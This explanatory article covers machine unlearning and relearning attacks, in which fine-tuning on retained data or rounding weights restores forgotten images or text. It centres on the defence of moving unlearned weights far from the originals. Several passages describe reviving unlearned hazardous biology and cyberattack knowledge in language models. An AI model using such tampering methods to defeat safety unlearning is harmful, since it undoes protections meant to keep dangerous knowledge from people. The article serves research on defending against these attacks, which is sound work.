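# Keeping unlearned models far from their original weights as a defence against recovery of forgotten data

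## What unlearning is, and how fine-tuning brings forgotten data back

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang posed the problem in 2015. Privacy was the first motive, because a company can delete a customer's record from its database and still run a model trained on it. Copyright holders have since asked for something similar, and developers of language models have tried using unlearning to remove what their models learned about pathogens and hacking.

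A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for using them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are wrong and small when they are right. Each step computes which change in the weights would lower the loss fastest on a small batch of examples, then moves the weights slightly in that direction. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to weights that have already been trained, usually with smaller steps and for a shorter time. Most unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual loss, and the attack used to recover the forgotten data is also fine-tuning.

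Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 photographs to sort animals into ten kinds, and one photographer then withdraws twenty of the photographs. These twenty show unusual animals, such as a hairless cat and a poodle clipped to look like a lion. They are the forget set, the other 980 are the retain set, and the classifier trained on all 1,000 is the original model. It labels all twenty correctly, largely because it has memorised them.

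Suppose the owner trains a new classifier from scratch on only the remaining 980 pictures. It may still classify ten of the twenty removed pictures correctly because of what it learned from the other cats and dogs. In this example, a model that had perfectly forgotten the twenty pictures would therefore get ten right. A score of zero would be suspicious, because getting every picture wrong requires some information about them.

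*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) proposed the defence of moving the weights far from the original, and this section uses its definitions. Exact unlearning completely removes the forget set's influence. Retraining without the forget set achieves this by construction, but every request requires a new training run. Splitting the data into shards and retraining only the parts a request affects reduces the computation, but in the worst case the amount is still prohibitive, and accuracy sometimes suffers.

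Approximate unlearning starts from the original weights θ₀ and edits them. A method U takes those weights, the retain set D_R and the forget set D_F, and returns new weights θ_U = U(θ₀, D_R, D_F). This takes a small fraction of the compute needed for training, and the resulting model is meant to behave like the retrained one. It is easy to match the retrained model on a simple score. For example, fine-tuning can raise the loss on the twenty photographs until half the answers are wrong, so that the unlearned classifier scores ten out of twenty, as the retrained one does. But the matching score does not show whether the influence of the photographs has gone.

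With language models, even defining what should be forgotten is difficult. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) gives the example of a newspaper that demands the removal of one investigative article about corporate pollution. The model should forget the names of whistleblowers that only this article reported, but keep what it learned about environmental regulation from other sources. Separating the two across millions of documents is hard, and retraining a large model without the article to see what it would still know is usually infeasible.

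### What the attacker has

A relearning attack is fine-tuning that brings back forgotten data or knowledge. In Siddiqui and colleagues' threat model, the defender holds the original model and may unlearn by any method. The attacker then gets the unlearned weights, the whole retain set and at most a few examples from the forget set, and tries to recover accuracy on the rest of the forget set with as few of those examples as possible. This limit is needed because anyone who holds the entire forget set can train on it. In the extreme version, the attacker has only the retain set, which the researchers suspect is also more realistic.

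For the animal classifier, the attacker downloads the unlearned weights, fine-tunes them on the 980 retained photographs plus perhaps two of the withdrawn ones, and counts how many of the remaining eighteen the model classifies correctly. Some improvement doesn't show that the model kept the forgotten data, since training on two photographs of hairless cats helps any model recognise a third. The retrained model therefore has to go through the same fine-tuning for comparison. An unlearned model is tamper resistant if the attack recovers no more of the forget set from it than from the retrained model. Siddiqui and colleagues found that many methods fail this test, with accuracy on forgotten images rising from around 50% to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on retained images alone.

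Anyone with enough computing power can run this attack on a model whose weights are published. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that keeping the weights private does not fully prevent it, because some providers sell fine-tuning as a service and a customer can run the attack through that service.

### The early evidence from language models

Hu and colleagues required that the fine-tuning text not contain the answer, so that a model could not simply relearn it from that text. One experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, whom no model can know from elsewhere. A small language model unlearned 200 of these pairs by gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss instead of lowering it. The attackers then fine-tuned it on pairs that never mentioned a particular book, and it produced the book's title again.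 Another model, which had unlearned the Harry Potter novels, produced the name "Hermione Granger" again after fine-tuning on excerpts that did not contain it. When unlearning was shallow, these attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Fine-tuning can bring forgotten data back without using any of the forget set. A judge model scored answers to questions about hazardous biology and computer security on a scale of 1 to 10. A model unlearned by gradient ascent averaged 1.27, and its average rose to 6.2 after fine-tuning on general paragraphs from public articles.

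A toy experiment in the same paper suggests why. The researchers trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, made it unlearn the pair, then fine-tuned it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The loss on "Mark" fell too, although the fine-tuning never trained on that name. Unlearning had lowered the probability of each name but not removed the association between them. Recovery depended strongly on how related the fine-tuning text was. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, a list of women's names did so 20% of the time, and gibberish 9%.

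Hu and colleagues also attacked checkpoints saved at different points during unlearning, and found that forgotten data was harder to recover from later checkpoints. This is an early hint that distance from the original model protects against recovery, but the checkpoints were compared by how far unlearning had progressed, not by a measured distance between weights. Gradient ascent also tends to damage a model's general abilities, so some late checkpoints may have resisted recovery because they were damaged.

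Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy recovered to more than 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Harsher unlearning, which greatly reduced accuracy on retained material, did not prevent this recovery.

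### Where robustness stands in 2026

Ordinary unlearning methods still survive only dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats an estimate from the same group of researchers that methods designed to resist tampering survive several hundred steps when outside teams attack them. Ghosal and colleagues reversed gradient-based unlearning of the Harry Potter books in fewer than ten steps. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tried 200 steps against older methods and its own new one, and none proved robust. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) found that brief fine-tuning revived unlearned knowledge but barely changed the retrained model.

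Some newer defences withstand relearning better. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that began at 57.6% accuracy on questions about cyberattacks. RMU, a widely used method that scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-set text, cut this to 28.7%, and a relearning attack brought it back to 54.6%. The paper's best combination of techniques cut accuracy to 25.9%, and the same attack raised it to only 31.6%. This is a strong result because the attacker could train on 80% of the forget set, far more than Siddiqui and colleagues allow.

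Other defences have also shown gains, but with clear limits. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a defended model answered 64% of test questions wrong after relearning on sixty biosecurity examples, compared with 37% for the undefended model. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) hardened the reasoning model QwQ so that deception stayed near 4% after ten relearning examples, but it was above 80% after twenty-five.

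Intervening earlier seems to make forgotten data harder to recover. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models from scratch on a corpus without most of its medical text, and interleaved occasional steps of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model to the level of one trained on the full corpus. At about one billion parameters, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens (word fragments), about twenty times as many as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised the requirement by a factor of less than 1.5.

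Researchers dispute how much of filtering's own advantage is real. Attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, multiplies "query" numbers by "key" numbers. Scaling all the queries up by eight and all the keys down by eight therefore leaves the output unchanged, but it changes how fine-tuning proceeds. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) applied this rescaling to a model whose training data had excluded biothreat text. The model reached 69.3% training accuracy within 293 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 58.5% without the rescaling. An unfiltered model reached 68.9%.

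### Why a model that has barely moved is easy to pull back

Siddiqui and colleagues hypothesise that vulnerable models have not moved "far enough" from the original weights. The loss can be pictured as a landscape over all possible weights. The original animal classifier sits in a valley where the loss is low on all 1,000 photographs. A gentle unlearning method pushes it a short way up the side, just far enough to spoil its answers on the twenty. Fine-tuning on the 980 then rolls it back down to roughly where it started, which restores its answers on the twenty as well. The retrained model lies in a different valley, which it reached without the withdrawn photographs. This picture proves nothing, but it explains how an attack can work without a single forgotten example.

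Rosati and colleagues analyse a one-weight model in which the effect of distance on recovery can be calculated exactly. The model outputs its weight θ whatever the input, and its loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is the forgotten answer. Each fine-tuning step of size γ on that answer multiplies the gap between θ and y by 1 − γ. Let y be 1 and γ be 0.1, and call the answer recovered once the gap falls below 0.05. A model that unlearning has moved only to 0.9 needs 7 steps to recover the answer, while one at 0 needs 29 and one at −9 needs 51. Distance therefore slows recovery only logarithmically, with a tenfold increase in the gap adding about 22 steps, and a larger step size would shorten all three attacks. If distance gives strong protection in real networks, the shape of the loss landscape must contribute as well as the distance itself.

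Work on large models offers suggestive support. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares two ways of applying the same unlearning objectives. The one that shifts internal representations farther under RMU also leaves less text for a relearning attack to extract. The paper suggests that the larger shift may explain this, but it measures the shift in representations, while the defence concerns distance in weights. Hu and colleagues found unlearning easier to undo when it had altered only a small fraction of a model's parameters.

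The query-and-key trick is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the hypothesis, though. Multiplying a large block of weights by eight moves a model far from its original weights, but in that experiment it made the model learn the harmful material faster.

### Rewarding distance instead of penalising it

Weight distance is the Euclidean length of the change in a model's weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a model had three weights and they changed by 1, 2 and 2, the distance would be 3.

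Much of machine learning does the opposite of this defence and keeps models close to their original weights. When engineers fine-tune a model for a new task and want it to keep its old abilities, they often add a term to the loss that grows with the distance from the starting weights. Several unlearning methods also limit how far the model changes, but they constrain its behaviour rather than its weights. SCRUB keeps the model's output probabilities on the retain set close to the original ones, and Circuit Breakers does the same with internal representations. Both also push the model away from its old behaviour on the forget set. Siddiqui and colleagues found both methods easy to reverse.

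Weight Dist Reg, the most direct form of the new defence, lowers the loss on the retain set while increasing the distance from the original weights. To do this, it subtracts the distance from the loss that the optimiser minimises. The name can mislead, because "regularisation" usually suggests holding a model back. An implementer who adds the distance instead will keep the classifier close to the weights that memorised the twenty photographs. Weight decay, a standard regulariser, differs in that it penalises distance from zero, so it can move a model away from its starting point.

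A model's weights can move far from their original values without the model forgetting everything, because many weight settings, including the retrained model's, give nearly the same answers on the 980 retained photographs. Other methods preserve what the model should remember by keeping the weights close to the originals. Weight Dist Reg instead uses the retain-set loss, which penalises weights that stop the classifier from recognising an ordinary cat.

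## Building a test that shows whether forgotten data can be recovered

To test whether distance protects a model, recovery must be easy to measure and have only one plausible cause. This is difficult with language models. It is hard to define what a model should forget, its answers depend on how a question is phrased, and it may infer a forgotten fact from others it retains. Siddiqui and colleagues used small image classifiers instead, where the forget set is an exact list of pictures and accuracy is a good enough measure of success. Training takes only about three hours on one graphics card, so they could also produce the retrained model and compare against it directly.

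### The protocol

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

1. Train the original model on all 50,000 images for 300 epochs. Train the retrained model from the same random starting weights, without the forget set.
2. Choose 500 images to forget. They are either a tenth of the airplane class or 1% of the whole dataset, drawn from every class.
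3. Run the unlearning method for 100 epochs at a learning rate (step size) of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate used in training.
4. Attack the unlearned model by fine-tuning it for 10 epochs, at the same small learning rate, on the 49,500 retained images plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten ones. Do exactly the same to the retrained model.
5. Score both models on forgotten images that the attack did not use, and on the ordinary test set to see what happened to utility.

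Write S for the forgotten images that the attacker holds, A′ for the fine-tuning and θ_RS for the retrained model's weights. The number to look at is

Acc(A′(θ_U, D_R ∪ S)) − Acc(A′(θ_RS, D_R ∪ S)),

where Acc is accuracy on the forgotten images outside S. A tamper-resistant model brings this difference to zero or below. If an attack takes an unlearned model to 90% and the retrained model to 48%, the 42 extra points are influence that unlearning failed to remove.

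The 100 epochs of unlearning take about two and a half hours, nearly as long as training from scratch, so an owner with that much time could simply retrain. Siddiqui and colleagues fixed a large budget so that slow methods would not look worse than fast ones just for lack of time, which means that a method's failure in this test can't be attributed to too little training.

### Why the forgotten images must be atypical

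Recovery is visible only on images that the retrained model gets wrong. In the animal classifier, an ordinary tabby cat would be a useless test image because a model that never saw that photograph still classifies it as a cat. The hairless cat and the poodle clipped like a lion are much better test images because a model that never saw them is more likely to misclassify them.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) defines the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a model trained on the full dataset labels it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without that example does. If models trained on the full dataset always label the poodle correctly, and models trained without it do so 30% of the time, its memorisation is 0.7. The tabby's memorisation is close to zero, so there is almost nothing for unlearning to remove or for an attacker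 to recover.

Siddiqui and colleagues found atypical images using consistency scores that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had computed for *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. An image's consistency score is the expected accuracy, on that image, of models trained without it, averaged over training sets of different sizes. Estimating this naively for CIFAR-10 would take more than two trillion training runs. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues instead trained 2,000 models at each size from 10% to 90% of the data, and used each model to score every image left out of its training set. Networks fit nearly all of their training images, so an image's memorisation is roughly one minus its consistency score.

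Some of the images at the bottom of this ranking probably have the wrong label. Others are ambiguous or show an object in an unusual form, such as a forest on fire. Jiang and colleagues found that models still did worse than chance on some of these images even after training on 90% of the dataset, because the regular examples led the models to put the ambiguous ones in the wrong class. When a model does return the dataset's label for such an image, memorisation is by far the most likely explanation.

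Siddiqui and colleagues ran the protocol on typical, random and atypical airplanes. On typical ones, the retrained model was essentially perfect before any attack, and every unlearned model was too after the attack. Random Relabeling, one of the methods described below, initially made the classifier fail on typical airplanes, but this took it far from the retrained model, which unlearning is meant to match. Random airplanes were hardly more informative, since most of them are typical too. If the retrained model scores 98%, even complete recovery can add only two points. On atypical airplanes, the retrained model scored just under 50%, so recovery could add more than 50 points.

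This can mislead anyone who audits unlearning on a random sample of deleted records. Using a different kind of attack, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that evaluations on random samples underestimate how much unlearned models leak. But choosing atypical images also limits the results to records that a model had to memorise. An average deletion request would show much less recovery because there was less to remove.

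### Recovery from retained images alone

Three widely used types of unlearning failed the test badly. SCRUB (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, 2023) adjusts the model's outputs, alternating between forgotten and retained images. Circuit Breakers adjusts the model's internal representations. Random Relabeling trains the model on forgotten images with random labels, and Siddiqui and colleagues used an aggressive version that draws new labels at every step.

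After unlearning, all three had a forget-set accuracy near 50% on the atypical airplanes, about the same as the retrained model, so they would have passed a test based on that number alone. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on only retained images then raised their accuracy to nearly 100%. The retrained model's accuracy barely changed after the same fine-tuning.

The retrained model's result rules out the explanation that extra training simply makes a better classifier. The only relevant difference is that the unlearned models were derived from a model trained on the forgotten images.

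Giving the attacker some forgotten images has less effect than one might expect, because the vulnerable methods' accuracy is already almost as high as it can go. The retrained model's accuracy rises slightly as the attacker receives more of these images, up to 100, presumably because some unusual airplanes resemble others. When the 500 images come from all ten classes, this rise disappears, since an unusual image from one class helps little in recognizing an unusual image from another. The retrained model's accuracy then stays very low throughout, while many unlearned models again reach nearly 100%. This second version is harder for the unlearning methods and spreads out their results more, even before the attack, but it ranks them in much the same order. In both versions, the methods that act directly on the weights allow less of the forgotten data to be recovered.

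The same pattern appears with larger photographs, though less clearly. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fine-tuning on retained images raised SCRUB's accuracy on atypical forgotten images from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the retrained model's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. SCRUB had not unlearned these images well, so the attack had less forgetting to reverse.

### Do the retained images themselves matter?

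An attacker may not have the original training data, so Siddiqui and colleagues repeated the attack on SCRUB with CIFAR-10's test images in place of the retained training images. The test images come from the same distribution, but the model had never trained on them. The researchers also tried test images degraded by heavy JPEG compression.

Recovery was weaker in both cases. The gap was largest when the attacker had few or no forgotten images and shrank as the number grew, probably because the forgotten images themselves then accounted for most of the recovery. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that data the model has already seen is especially good at recovering other data from the same training run. They connect this with the odd finding that a model trained on documents in a fixed, repeating order begins to recover a document shortly before seeing it again.

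Some of the gap may come from a difference in the number of updates. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so ten passes over them give about a fifth as many updates as ten passes over the retain set. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison at an equal number of updates. The experiment also covers only SCRUB, so it is weak evidence that keeping the retain set private would protect models in general.

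### Why a simple membership test misses the problem

Researchers often judge unlearning by membership inference, in which an attacker tries to guess whether an example was in the training data. Kurmanji and colleagues describe a basic version that trains a small classifier to distinguish forgotten images from an equal number of unseen test images, using only the unlearned model's loss on each image. An accuracy of 50%, which is chance, would mean that the classifier cannot tell the two groups apart.

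Siddiqui and colleagues ran this test on their unlearned models. The table lists the results alongside those of the relearning attack on atypical airplanes.

| Model | Membership guesses that were correct | Forget-set accuracy after fine-tuning on retained images |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 52.2% | just under 50% |
| SCRUB | 51.6% | nearly 100% |
| Circuit Breakers | 55.0% | nearly 100% |
| Random Relabeling | 94.8% | nearly 100% |

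SCRUB scores slightly closer to chance than a model that never saw the forgotten images. The test does detect Random Relabeling, probably because constant relabelling pushes the model towards uniform guesses and gives the forgotten images an unusual loss. Every other unlearning method scored between 48.4% and 55.0%, whether or not it resisted recovery. Weight Distortion, which resists recovery well, scored less than two points from Circuit Breakers, which hardly resists it.

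The test fails because it measures the model's current losses, whereas recovery depends on how the weights respond to further training. SCRUB works on the outputs, so it can make them look right while the weights remain close to the ones that had memorised the images.

This test can also mislead when the forgotten images are atypical. Kurmanji and colleagues warn that the comparison images must come from the same distribution as the forget set. Suppose the retrained model correctly labels half of the forgotten images and 90% of ordinary test images. An attacker who guesses "forgotten" whenever the label is wrong would be right 70% of the time without detecting membership. The retrained model's 52.2% suggests that the two groups in this experiment were about equally hard, but Siddiqui and colleagues do not explain how they matched them.

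Stronger membership tests exist. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) argues that weak tests made many approximate (or "inexact") unlearning methods look more private than they were. These methods tend to optimise an average measure of forgetting, which can hide a few badly exposed individuals. Many also increased leakage about people whose data stayed in the training set.

Better attacks therefore judge each example separately. Kurmanji and colleagues built one by training 256 extra models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and running unlearning on 10,000 different forget sets for each. This showed them how confident models typically were about each image in the class under attack, both when they had unlearned it and when they had never seen it. Naderloui and colleagues aimed a similar attack at especially vulnerable images. It identified at least 20% of the CIFAR-10 images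 unlearned by a method based on gradient ascent, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Siddiqui and colleagues say a more complex membership test might predict which models are open to relearning, but they tried only the basic one.

### Gaps in the protocol

Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment once, arguing that the vulnerability is stable and the differences are already large. That is reasonable for a jump from 50% to nearly 100%, but less so for ranking methods that lie a few points apart. When the attacker has 100 of the forgotten images, 400 remain for scoring, and an accuracy near 50% on 400 images has a standard error of 2.5 points even before any variation between training runs. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) is more careful. It attacks a language model with half of the unlearned authors, tests it on the other half, compares it with a retrained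 model attacked in the same way, and averages three runs of the attack with different random seeds.

The models are also small, and they choose among only ten answers, whereas a language model can express forgotten knowledge in many ways. The test uses one learning rate and one length of fine-tuning, so a more determined attacker might still break the methods that survive. Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a quite different attack, storing the weights with fewer bits, which can bring back unlearned text in language models. It recovered nothing from the image classifiers, whose forget-set accuracy stayed level until the precision fell to about 8 bits and the models stopped working altogether.

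The choice of attack data also matters. In language models, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on forgotten and retained data together recovered the most from every method they tested. Some models looked robust after fine-tuning on retained data alone but recovered most of the forgotten content after fine-tuning on both. The test is therefore worth running with 10 and 100 forgotten images even on a method that passes with none.

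At the other extreme, an attacker may have no data at all. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, attacked classifiers that had unlearned a whole class, using only the released weights and the name of the class. They generated random vectors of the size that the classifier's last layer takes as input, and used that layer to label them. The vectors with the most confident labels kept those labels and served as a substitute for retained data. The least confident ones, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, were relabelled as the forgotten class. Training just the last layer on this artificial set recovered the forgotten class for several leading unlearning methods, across three datasets and three network designs. A model retrained without the class can also gain some accuracy on it this way, because features learned from other classes help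 to separate it. Only some of the unlearned models recovered more than the retrained one did.

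## Measuring how far the unlearned weights have moved

Running a relearning attack takes time, and judging the result requires a retrained model for comparison. A measurement that used only the original and unlearned weights, which the defender already has, would take much less work. Siddiqui and colleagues tried two, weight distance and linear mode connectivity, and found that both help predict which unlearned models resist recovery.

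### Computing the distance

In symbols, the weight distance defined earlier is

‖θ_U − θ₀‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (θ_U,i − θ₀,i)² ),

where i runs over the weights of every layer together.

The sum should not include the running averages stored in ResNet-18's batch-norm layers. These layers standardise the signals passing through the network, and they keep running averages of the signals' means and variances for use after training. Siddiqui and colleagues leave these statistics out because they summarise the data and gradient steps do not set them. Subtracting two complete model files in PyTorch, a common software library, will include them, along with a counter of training batches in each batch-norm layer. That counter rises by about 38,700 over 100 epochs of unlearning, which would hide any real change in the weights.

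Suppose a defender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights, as Weight Distortion does before it fine-tunes. The squared changes average 0.02² = 0.0004 and add up to about 4,400, so the distance is √4,400, or about 66. This can also be calculated directly as 0.02 × √11,000,000. With so many weights, the random variations average out, so fresh noise would give almost exactly the same distance.

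Whether 66 is far depends on how far an attacker can move the weights. The attack described earlier takes about 3,870 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. If it uses Adam, the optimiser from the original training, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. The attack would then cover a distance of at most about 130 if each weight kept moving in the same direction, and about 2 if the steps pointed in random directions. This rough calculation suggests that an attack of this length would struggle to undo a move of 66 but could easily undo a move of 2. A longer attack or a larger learning rate would reach farther.

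Distances are comparable only between models of the same size. The same noise on ResNet-34, which has about 21 million weights, gives a distance of 92. Dividing by the square root of the number of weights gives the typical change per weight, which is 0.02 in both cases. The distance also doesn't show where the change happened. In the smaller model, moving a single weight by 66 gives the same distance as moving all of them by 0.02. Siddiqui and colleagues leave to future work the question of which layers matter most.

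### Looking for a barrier between two models

A test of linear mode connectivity checks whether the loss stays low along the straight line between two models' weights. If the loss is pictured as a landscape, the line stays on low ground when both models are in the same valley, but crosses a ridge when they are in different valleys.

1. Choose a mixing weight α between 0 and 1 and compute (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_U for every weight. An α of 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the unlearned model, and 0.5 gives their average.
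2. Put the mixed weights into the network, without any training, and measure its accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets.
3. Repeat this for perhaps eleven evenly spaced values of α and plot accuracy against α.
4. Look for a dip in accuracy between the two ends.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines the height of the barrier as the highest error along the line minus the average error at its two ends. If the end models misclassify 6% and 8% of test images, and the worst model on the line misclassifies 70%, the barrier is 63 percentage points. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero.

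*Model Merging* (2026) gives the same definition in terms of loss, and adds the condition that the two ends have a similar loss. Unlearning breaks this condition on the forget set, because the original model is nearly perfect there and the unlearned one should not be. Forget-set accuracy will fall along the line even without a ridge of high loss, so the retain-set and test-set curves should be used to check for one.

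Siddiqui and colleagues mix the batch-norm statistics in the same proportions as the weights, but the mixed statistics may not fit the signals that the mixed network produces. *REPAIR* (2022) shows that the signals inside a mixed network tend to lose their variance, which harms accuracy for reasons unrelated to any ridge between the two models. Correcting this cut the barrier between two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from 16% to 1.5%. That experiment first reordered one network's units to match the other's, so the figures do not carry over directly to unlearning. The size of the drop is still a reason to recompute the statistics from training images at every value of α before trusting a barrier.

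### What the two measures found

The table lists the unlearning methods that Siddiqui and colleagues compared on atypical CIFAR-10 airplanes, from the smallest weight distance to the largest.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Random Relabeling | trains on random labels for the forgotten images |
| SCRUB | pushes outputs on forgotten images away from the original model's |
| NegGrad+ | alternates between raising the loss on forgotten images and lowering it on retained ones |
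| Circuit Breakers | pushes internal representations of forgotten images away from the original ones |
| SSD | shrinks weights that matter especially to the forgotten images, then fine-tunes on retained ones |
| CBFT | raises the loss halfway between the original and unlearned weights |
| L1 Sparse | fine-tunes on retained images with a penalty on the weights' absolute size |
| Weight Dropout | sets 20% of the weights to zero, then fine-tunes on retained images |
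| Weight Attenuation | halves every weight, then fine-tunes on retained images |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | fine-tunes on retained images with weight decay |
| Weight Distortion | adds noise to every weight, then fine-tunes on retained images |
| Weight Dist Reg | rewards distance while lowering the loss on retained images |

Random Relabeling, SCRUB and Circuit Breakers failed worst under attack, and all three moved the weights only a small distance. L1 Sparse and Catastrophic Forgetting moved them farther and resisted better, and the last two methods in the table moved them farthest and resisted better still. Fine-tuning on the retain set without a regulariser did not make the model forget the images even before an attack.

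The ranking compares twelve methods using single runs, and the methods differ in many ways besides distance. Weight Dist Reg provides better evidence, because the researchers used it to increase the distance deliberately and resistance to recovery rose. Even so, the methods that resisted best also had the lowest test accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance.

The barrier test gave similar results. A high barrier separated the original model from the retrained one, although both started from the same random weights. Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse also produced models separated from the original by a barrier, but SCRUB did not.

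Sensitivity early in training helps explain why the retrained model lands so far from the original. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues found that tiny disturbances at the start of training reliably make otherwise identical networks diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on. Leaving out 1% of the images disturbs the retrained model from its first steps. An approximate method starts from a finished model, long after the sensitive period, so a small disturbance is much less likely to move it into another valley of the loss landscape.

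The same finding shows why neither measure can certify forgetting. Suppose the owner of the animal classifier retrained it on all 1,000 photographs, including the twenty withdrawn ones, but in a different order. The new model would probably be far from the original and separated from it by a barrier, yet it would have memorised the poodle just as well. Distance can only help if the training that produces it does not also teach the model the forgotten data.

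Siddiqui and colleagues judged distance the more reliable predictor because of their results with CBFT. This method produced a larger barrier than the other unlearning methods, but it moved the weights relatively little and resisted recovery less well than Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg. They suspect this is because CBFT works through the model's outputs and affects the weights only indirectly.

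There is also a geometric reason to distrust a deliberately built barrier. CBFT raises the loss at the midpoint of one straight line, but fine-tuning need not follow that line. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reviews experiments in which curved paths of low loss joined independently trained networks. An attacker's fine-tuning may likewise go around the barrier. However, CBFT resisted recovery well on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, so barriers may still be a useful defence.

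Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, introduce a metric that reflects changes in both the weights and the predictions. They argue that existing evaluations measure only predictions.

### When rounding brings forgotten text back

If unlearning moves the weights only very slightly, the forgotten data can return even without an attacker. Companies often quantise language models, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantisation can restore text a model had apparently forgotten.

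Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. With N bits, the spacing is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 2^(N−1). In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight is 200, so with 4 bits the spacing is 25 and every weight from −12.5 to 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 8, both values round to zero and the change disappears. With 8 bits the spacing is about 1.6, so the two values round to roughly 3.1 and 7.8 and most of the change survives. When unlearning has changed most weights by much less than the spacing, the rounded unlearned model is nearly the same as the rounded original.

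The experiments fit this account. Zhang and colleagues made language models unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, using gradient ascent or a gentler variant. Models unlearned with methods that also tried to preserve utility kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. In one case, an unlearned model's score for reproducing the novels word for word rose from 13.0 to 75.6 after 4-bit rounding. The retrained model's score went from 14.3 to 13.6, so rounding does not in itself make models better able to reproduce the books.

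Gradient ascent with no attempt to preserve utility showed no recovery of the novels, but it also destroyed the model's ability to answer questions about retained material. Zhang and colleagues attribute recovery to the small learning rates that researchers choose to avoid such damage. These are typically 0.00001 or less, whereas Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model was trained at a peak of 0.0003. They instead used a larger learning rate, but only on the parts of the network most relevant to the forgotten text. With this change, the method that had jumped to 75.6 scored 16.4 after rounding. But the results were very sensitive to the settings, and one variant lost all its accuracy on a test of factual knowledge.

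Siddiqui and colleagues found that rounding did not recover forgotten data in their image classifiers. They suggest that language models are more vulnerable because they have many more weights, so unlearning changes each one very little. Another possible reason is that the classifiers stopped working at around 8 bits, before reaching the coarser 4-bit rounding that restored the language models' text. Fine-tuning recovered the images forgotten with SCRUB, but rounding did not, so passing one test is little evidence of passing the other.

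The test can give a false alarm when the forget set is a single class. When rounding broke the classifiers, most of them labelled every image as an airplane, so their accuracy on the forgotten airplanes reached 100% even though they had not recovered the forgotten data.

### Moving the weights without changing the model

A more basic objection is that forgetting is a change in what the network does, and many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs. A large distance from the original weights therefore doesn't establish that the network has forgotten anything.

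A ResNet's weights can move far from their original values while the model keeps every memorised image. ResNets use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If a unit has an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2, an input of 3 becomes 1.5 at the unit and contributes 3 to the next layer. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 changes them to 5 and 0.2. The same input then becomes 15 at the unit and still contributes 3. The two weights have moved a distance of about 4.8, but the output is the same for every input. Repeating this across the network can make the distance arbitrarily large.

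The barrier test also fails on this example. Halfway between the two versions, the weights are 2.75 and 1.1, so the contribution is about 9 instead of 3. A straight line between two networks that compute the same function can therefore pass through networks that compute quite a different one.

Zhao and colleagues list many such symmetries. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, also leaves the outputs unchanged, so Altıntaş and colleagues measured distances and barriers again after matching up the units. Multiplying the weights that feed a batch-norm layer by any positive number doesn't change the outputs either, because the layer standardises the result.

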